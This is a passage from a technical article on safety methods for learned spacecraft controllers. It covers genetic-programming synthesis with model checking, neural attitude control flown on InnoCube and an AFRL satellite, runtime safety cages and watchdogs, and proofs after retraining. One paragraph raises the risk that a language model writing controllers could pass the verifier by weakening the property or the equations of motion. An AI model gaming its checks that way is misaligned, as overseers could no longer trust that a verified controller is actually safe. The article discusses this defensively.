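For example, suppose a program has ten lines, each with ten possible instructions, and only one of the ten billion combinations is correct. A yes-or-no score gives no guidance until the search finds that combination. If the score instead counted the correct lines, the search could fix one line at a time and would need at most about 100 tries. In real programs, a line may be correct only in combination with others, but even a rough measure of progress greatly shortens the search.

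*MCGP*, by Katz and Peled, describes a tool that obtains such a measure from the graph of states that the model checker builds. The tool calculates to what extent a program satisfies a property. A program that violates the property in some runs could, for instance, score higher than one that violates it in every run. Katz and Peled call choosing the score the main challenge, because it has to reflect how far a program is from a correct one.

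A graded score can easily mislead the search. A program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies the safety property, so it could score well even though it is useless. Small changes that let a process use the resource may break the safety property before they satisfy the liveness property, which lowers the score and leaves the search stuck.

The tool rediscovered classical mutual exclusion algorithms that use two or three shared bits. *Genetic programming and model checking* (Katz and Peled, 2008) then added requirements about which variables each process may use, to make the task more realistic. Katz and Peled acknowledge in *Synthesis of parametric programs using genetic programming and model checking* that the method is not fully automatic, because a user has to tune it.

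| | Verdier and Mazo | Katz and Peled |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Formula for a controller, with a certificate | Program |
| Model | Equations of motion | Finite set of states |
| Graded score | Size of the violations at sample states | How far the model checker finds each property satisfied |
| Final check | Solver proves the conditions over a whole region | Model checker searches every state |

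Verdier and Mazo compute graded scores by testing candidates at sample states, which takes little computation, and run the solver only on candidates that pass. Katz and Peled use the model checker to compute the scores, even for unfinished programs. Because Katz and Peled's method runs the model checker so often, it suits programs of tens to a couple of hundred lines. The code that hands control of a spacecraft from a network to its backup could be that short.

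A language model could also propose the candidates in either method, writing a whole controller at once instead of mutating a tree. This might help most where random search does badly, as it did with the power converter, because the model could suggest forms an expert would try. The final check would work the same way, since a proof doesn't depend on where the formula came from. But the language model must not be able to edit the property or the equations of motion, because weakening either could be an easier way to pass the check than finding a safe controller.

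## Neural networks that have steered satellites in orbit

Two neural networks have turned satellites in orbit, one in October 2025 and the other in a flight that its operators announced in July 2026. Neither had a safety proof, and none of the networks with safety proofs described in the earlier sections has flown in space.

Both networks controlled attitude, the direction a satellite points. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that researchers chose this task for early experiments because a satellite turns about only three axes, which makes training simpler, and because mistakes are less dangerous. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or radio contact, but it stays in its orbit.

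### LeLaR on InnoCube

The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that launched in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe the network that turned it. (The name comes from the German for "learning attitude control".)

The satellite turns with three reaction wheels, one for each axis. Once a second, the network reads 39 numbers and outputs a torque for each wheel. The inputs include the last command and the attitude error, turn rate, wheel speeds and magnetic field, most of them for both the current and the previous second, which gives the network data on how the satellite responded. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 11,000 parameters, and one pass takes 38 milliseconds on a 40 MHz processor.

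The units are SiLUs, which output x/(1 + e^(−x)). The function resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, so a solver cannot split it into linear cases. A verifier would have to enclose each curve between straight lines, as Teuber and colleagues did with the v² term in their car-following formula.

The wheel network first trained in simulation for 500 million one-second steps, or about 16 years of simulated flight. It received the highest reward within about 1 degree of the target and lost reward for turning away. To prepare it for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, the team varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis and added sensor noise based on measurements of a test model in a vacuum chamber.

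On 30 October 2025, the network took control of the real satellite, which was tumbling at almost 3 degrees per second and had to turn through about 149 degrees. After 114 seconds, all three axes had settled within 1 degree of the target. They stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of data.

InnoCube has no star tracker, so it calculated its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings from the start of the manoeuvre. A gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would add up to almost 4 degrees over the manoeuvre without showing in the data. The 1-degree figure therefore measures how well the network controlled the calculated attitude, and the true error may have been larger.

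### Wheels that didn't match the simulator

In orbit, each wheel responded to commands only after a random delay of up to about 20 seconds from start-up. Wheels sometimes stopped responding near zero speed, and their measured speeds could jump suddenly. One reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's attitude stayed the same. A real jump of that size would have changed the satellite's turn rate by about 6 degrees per second, so the measurement was wrong.

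The simulator included none of this, and Djebko and colleagues deliberately left it unchanged to see whether the network could still control the satellite. It could, but manoeuvres took longer than in simulation. In December, a retrained version made the same 120-degree turn six times, and the satellite took an average of 69 seconds to settle, compared with 37 seconds in simulation. During another manoeuvre, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then changed speed abruptly, and the satellite settled after 132 seconds.

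The retrained network settled within 1 degree in all 15 reported manoeuvres. By the rule of thumb from the docking tests, that excludes only failure rates above about 20%. InnoCube's classical controller settled within 1 degree in 5 of 13 similar manoeuvres. The difference isn't strong evidence for learned controllers, because the engineers had tuned the classical one for a mission that never needed to point more accurately than 17 degrees. The classical controller also gave smoother commands.

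A proof based on the training simulator wouldn't have covered these flights. The value of a certificate like the one for docking has to fall at every step until the satellite reaches its target. If the wheels ignore commands for 20 seconds, a satellite turning at 3 degrees per second rotates 60 degrees, possibly away from the target, and no network can prevent it. Engineers could limit the proof to the motion after all the wheels respond, but it would not cover wheels that stop responding mid-manoeuvre.

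### The Safety Cage

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes Europe's space engineering standards, published a machine learning handbook in 2024. The handbook proposes surrounding a learned component with a "safety cage", a set of rules that trigger an intervention before the system reaches a dangerous state. The InnoCube team built a safety cage and chose its rules using a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rank the consequences.

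The analysis identified three main dangers:

- A faulty controller could use the wheels to spin the satellite faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain its flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and make solar power less effective.
- Disturbances can build up momentum in the wheels, and the satellite takes up this momentum when the wheels switch off.
- Wrong commands to the magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, could slowly spin the satellite up.

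The Safety Cage therefore limits wheel torque, wheel speed and the satellite's turn rate. The team also capped each experiment at 15 minutes, partly to save power.

The wheel-speed limits provide some protection regardless of what the network does, because a wheel can only turn the satellite by changing its own speed. For a satellite that starts at rest with its wheels stopped, the inertias given by Djebko and colleagues lead to these maximum turn rates:

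| Axis | Wheel limit, first flight (rpm) | Maximum turn rate (°/s) | Later wheel limit (rpm) | Maximum turn rate (°/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 8 | 1,500 | 12 |
| Y | 1,000 | 8 | 1,500 | 12 |
| Z (long axis) | 500 | 17 | 700 | 24 |

On the first flight, these limits would have kept a satellite that started at rest below 20 degrees per second. But InnoCube was already tumbling, which could have added about 10 degrees per second around its long axis. Under the later limits, the long-axis wheel alone could push the satellite past 20 degrees per second. The Cage therefore also has to measure the turn rate. At the highest permitted torque, the rate around the long axis rises by about 3.5 degrees per second every second, so a monitor that checks once a second would detect a violation before the rate rose much further.

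If a measurement breaks a limit, the monitor disables the network and the satellite stops commanding its wheels and magnetorquers. After a set time, it switches the wheels off, and an operator has to reset the system. This idle state is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and generates more power than it uses even while tumbling.

The arrangement resembles Simplex, with a backup controller that does nothing. Such a backup would not work for the docking craft, which would keep drifting towards the dock if its thrusters stopped. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a robot in contact with another object may have to hold on or back away in a controlled way.

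The network on the first flight had trained without a limit on its turn rate, because the team tightened the safety requirements only after deployment. It had also trained with wheels that could accelerate at 336 rpm per second, but the limit in flight was 50. It still worked, though a larger turn could have triggered a shutdown. The team then trained it for another billion steps with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the Cage's limit. They also penalised abrupt changes in torque, to stop the network from exploiting the new reward by switching its commands back and forth.

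The Safety Cage never had to intervene. That is good evidence that the network behaved well on these manoeuvres, but the flights did not test whether the shutdown works in orbit. Operators can change the limits by radio, so they could test the shutdown by setting a wheel-speed limit low enough for an ordinary turn to exceed it.

Djebko and colleagues call for research on formal verification to complement the Cage. The Cage itself would be an easy place to start, because its short, hand-written rules suit a model checker such as SPIN.

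### A network that chose where to point

On 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention. The satellite had to point a sensor in a required direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached that direction, the network turned the sensor away and maintained the minimum separation.

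LeLaR commanded the wheels directly. AFRL's network output waypoints, which are attitudes for the satellite to turn to, and the satellite's attitude control system commanded the wheels. A wrong waypoint could still point the sensor at the Sun, but the network didn't have to stabilise the satellite from second to second.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the tests before the flight. The team first ran the network thousands of times in a simple simulator, including searches for difficult cases, and then in a more detailed one. Next, they ran the network ten times on the flight processor, connected to the detailed simulator. In eight further tests, they added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.

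All these tests ran in a closed loop. Engineers often test flight software with recorded data instead, which shows whether the program runs but not what effects its decisions have. The processor tests revealed that the network was sending new waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the waypoint commands were being calculated incorrectly. A proof about the network's weights alone could have missed both problems.

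After the flight, the team repeated the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences just after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulators were realistic, but the simulations weren't forecasts, because nobody knew the exact starting conditions in advance. The team also hadn't yet tested the hardware with faulty sensors or actuators, and most of the surprises on InnoCube came from the wheels.

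### An alarm six minutes early

The satellite also carried a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that the team fitted to simulated flights. It relates the activity of the network's hidden units to the probability of meeting two requirements, keeping the sensor within 30 degrees of its required direction and keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when a situation differs from those in the simulations.

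The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its required direction, though it stayed far enough from the Sun. The falling prediction would have given an operator nearly six minutes' warning.

This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and Hobbs and colleagues don't report how often the watchdog raises false alarms. The network also missed its pointing requirement because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. If the required direction is 15 degrees from the Sun, a sensor pointing another 30 degrees away is exactly at the 45-degree limit. If the required direction is any closer to the Sun, no controller can meet both requirements. An ordinary program that knows the orbit could calculate when the requirements will conflict.

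The flight did not show whether the watchdog can predict mistakes that nobody can calculate in advance, an ability that would make it more useful. It also did not test whether the watchdog recognises unfamiliar situations, because the outlier score stayed low.

Guardrails, AFRL's term for run time assurance, were also on board. According to AFRL, both the watchdog and the guardrails ran in "shadow mode", calculating how they would respond without the authority to intervene. AFRL's network did have authority during the flight, whereas Whitney and Melville had planned for the network on their satellite to receive data but not issue commands.

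Engineers can use a shadow test to measure how often a guardrail would intervene unnecessarily, without risking harm from a faulty one. But they can't observe what the satellite would have done after an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results to a later publication, so it is not yet clear whether the guardrails would have intervened at all.

The network's place in the control system also limits what a guardrail can do. A guardrail that receives only waypoints can replace an unsafe waypoint, but it can't directly limit wheel torque or turn rate. It can also miss danger between waypoints. If two waypoints are each 50 degrees from the Sun, on opposite sides of it, both are safe, but the shortest turn between them takes the sensor straight across the Sun, so a guardrail or proof has to cover the whole turn.

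### Could a proof have covered these flights?

Hobbs and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control because it can handle only limited state spaces and time horizons. The limit on time horizons does not always apply, since the control envelopes and the docking certificate both cover runs of any length.

The size of the state space limits which controllers can be verified. The planar docking proof covers four state variables, while InnoCube has at least nine: three for attitude, three for turn rates and three for wheel speeds. A grid with 100 points per variable would grow from 100 million points to 10^18. Certificates don't need a grid, but extra variables still make the solver's search much harder.

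A proof of Sun avoidance for AFRL's network might be more realistic. If the attitude control system carries out every turn as expected, the proof needs three variables, which Lin and colleagues' method can handle. Two angles describe where the sensor points, and a third gives the Sun's position on its known path. The hard part would be justifying the assumption about the turns, because the largest differences between simulation and flight occurred after large turns.

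The flights and the docking proof provide different kinds of evidence:

| | LeLaR | AFRL's network | Docking proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Wheel torques | Pointing waypoints | Thrust along two axes |
| Evidence of good behaviour | 16 reported manoeuvres in orbit | Ground tests and one reported flight | Solver checked every state covered by the model |
| Safeguard during operation | Limits and shutdown, never triggered | Watchdog and guardrails without authority | None |
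| Hardware faults | Coped with several unexpected ones | Not part of the hardware tests | Not in the model |

LeLaR's safety argument is the most convincing of the three for a real satellite. It depends on a few measured quantities and a safe idle state, so it would hold even if the network were useless. But it covers only damage to the satellite, and nobody has proved that the network will reach its target. The docking proof covers both safety and reaching the target, but only for a simulated craft.

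### Which flight was first?

Several teams claim a first, but most of the claims concern different levels of control:

| System | What the AI decided |
|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Which tasks to carry out and when |
| LeLaR, 2025 | How hard to accelerate each reaction wheel |
| Moon-tracking CubeSat, 2025–26 | Which pixels showed the Moon |
| AFRL's network, announced 2026 | Which attitude to turn to |

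Remote Agent's developers described it as the first closed-loop AI system to take control of a spacecraft, but it had no learned parts. Djebko and colleagues claim that their attitude controller was the first AI-based one to orient a spacecraft in orbit. An earlier European project, HOPAS, planned to have a learned controller adjust the commands of a conventional one on the OPS-SAT satellite, but its complete control loop ran only in simulation and ground tests.

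LeLaR's claim seems sound for satellites. Learned policies have also controlled Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues. In another Astrobee experiment, a network only supplied a starting trajectory for a conventional optimiser, which enforced the safety constraints and produced the final trajectory. A poor starting trajectory could make the optimiser slower or less likely to succeed.

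AFRL calls its flight a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors to AI that directly commands a spacecraft's orientation, but doesn't claim it was the first of its kind. LeLaR had already made that shift, at a lower level of control. Hobbs and colleagues credit LeLaR with commanding magnetorquers as well as wheels, but the version that flew commanded only the wheels. The original design had a second network for the magnetorquers, which the LeLaR team left out because its manoeuvres took more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), while a radio pass lasted at most about 12 minutes.

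Company reports are harder to assess. Ubotica's CogniSAT-6 reportedly uses onboard ship detection to decide where to look, and NVIDIA says in a blog post that Starcloud, a company it backs, trained a small language model in orbit. Lupu and colleagues include both in their survey of earlier missions, but note that they repeat some claims as stated in the literature. Neither description gives enough detail to assess a safety argument, and training a language model doesn't involve steering a satellite.

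### Training on board

LeLaR's and AFRL's networks were both trained on the ground. Lupu and colleagues, from the California Institute of Technology and the Aerospace Corporation, trained a network aboard a satellite and then used it to point the satellite at the Moon. They believe this was the first training on a graphics processor aboard a free-flying spacecraft. Other satellites had already trained smaller models on less powerful processors.

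The network marks the pixels that show the Moon in a thermal image, but it doesn't generate any commands. Hand-written code then finds the centre of those pixels, smooths its position over time, and calculates how far to turn.

The team trained the network on the ground, then fine-tuned it in orbit on 40 of the satellite's own images. People on Earth labelled the images and sent up the labels, which required sending 172 kB instead of the 6.5 MB needed for a new set of weights. In August 2025, two training runs took about 13 minutes in total, and the overlap between the network's markings and the correct ones exceeded 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

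Pointing at the Moon took much longer to get right. The first attempt, in November, failed when the code crashed. In the second, the calculation of the Moon's position went wrong, and in the next three the satellite still failed to track the Moon steadily. Two main causes were in the hand-written code: the program mistakenly commanded turns twice as large as needed, and the camera software used images that were several frames old.

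A simplified calculation shows why these errors matter. Let e be the distance in pixels from the Moon to the centre of the image, and g the fraction of that distance that each command tries to correct. If each command uses an image one step old, then

e_{k+1} = e_k − g·e_{k−1}

If the Moon starts 10 pixels from the centre, the distance changes as follows:

| Step | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
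| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −30 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | −1.25 |

The swings grow when g is 2, continue forever when g is 1, and die out when g is ½. The team lowered g in the same steps and also used more recent images. The satellite tracked the Moon with an average error of 7 pixels on 26 January 2026 and 14 pixels on 30 January. Most of the trouble came from code that engineers could have checked on paper, rather than from the network, which had no readable design.

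The satellite could tolerate these failures because it has no engine to change its orbit, it can contact the ground in almost any attitude, and its flight computer can switch off the experiment. But training on board could also overload the power system. In a ground test, short bursts of current during training exceeded what the system could supply, and the computer lost power after about 30 seconds. The team solved this by running the computer in a lower-power mode.

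### New weights and old proofs

A proof about a network depends on the network's weights. The earlier proof showed that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. If further training changes the first term to 1.6·ReLU(x), y reaches 1.6 at x = 1. The proof is still correct for the original network, but it doesn't apply to the retrained one that has replaced it on board.

Small changes don't always break the property. In this example, it holds for any multiplier on the first term from 0 up to, but not including, 1.5. Engineers could therefore prove the property for a range of weights, and the spacecraft could check that training has kept the weights within that range. This would be difficult for the docking controller, because its proof leaves almost no margin.

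More of the proof may still hold after retraining if the network only interprets images. Lin and colleagues' calculation uses only one fact about the perception network, a limit on its error. Engineers would have to establish this limit again after retraining, but the calculation still applies if the limit hasn't grown.

Old flight data can't replace a new proof after a controller is changed. Wang, Deng and colleagues point out that the changed controller may choose different commands, which would have led to states other than those recorded. They recommend new closed-loop tests that cover both the original operating conditions and the problem that prompted the change.

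The InnoCube team could replace the first network with the retrained one while the satellite was in orbit, because the Safety Cage only monitors measurements such as wheel speed and turn rate. Its rules don't depend on the network's weights, so they remained valid after the change.

Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move from training on the ground, through regular updates from the ground, to training on board. Engineers can repeat the tests and proofs before each upload from the ground. The five-stage docking proof took less than eight hours, including training, so there would be plenty of time to repeat it for a weekly update. Once training moves on board, Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. These would need authority to intervene, which AFRL's did not have on its first flight.
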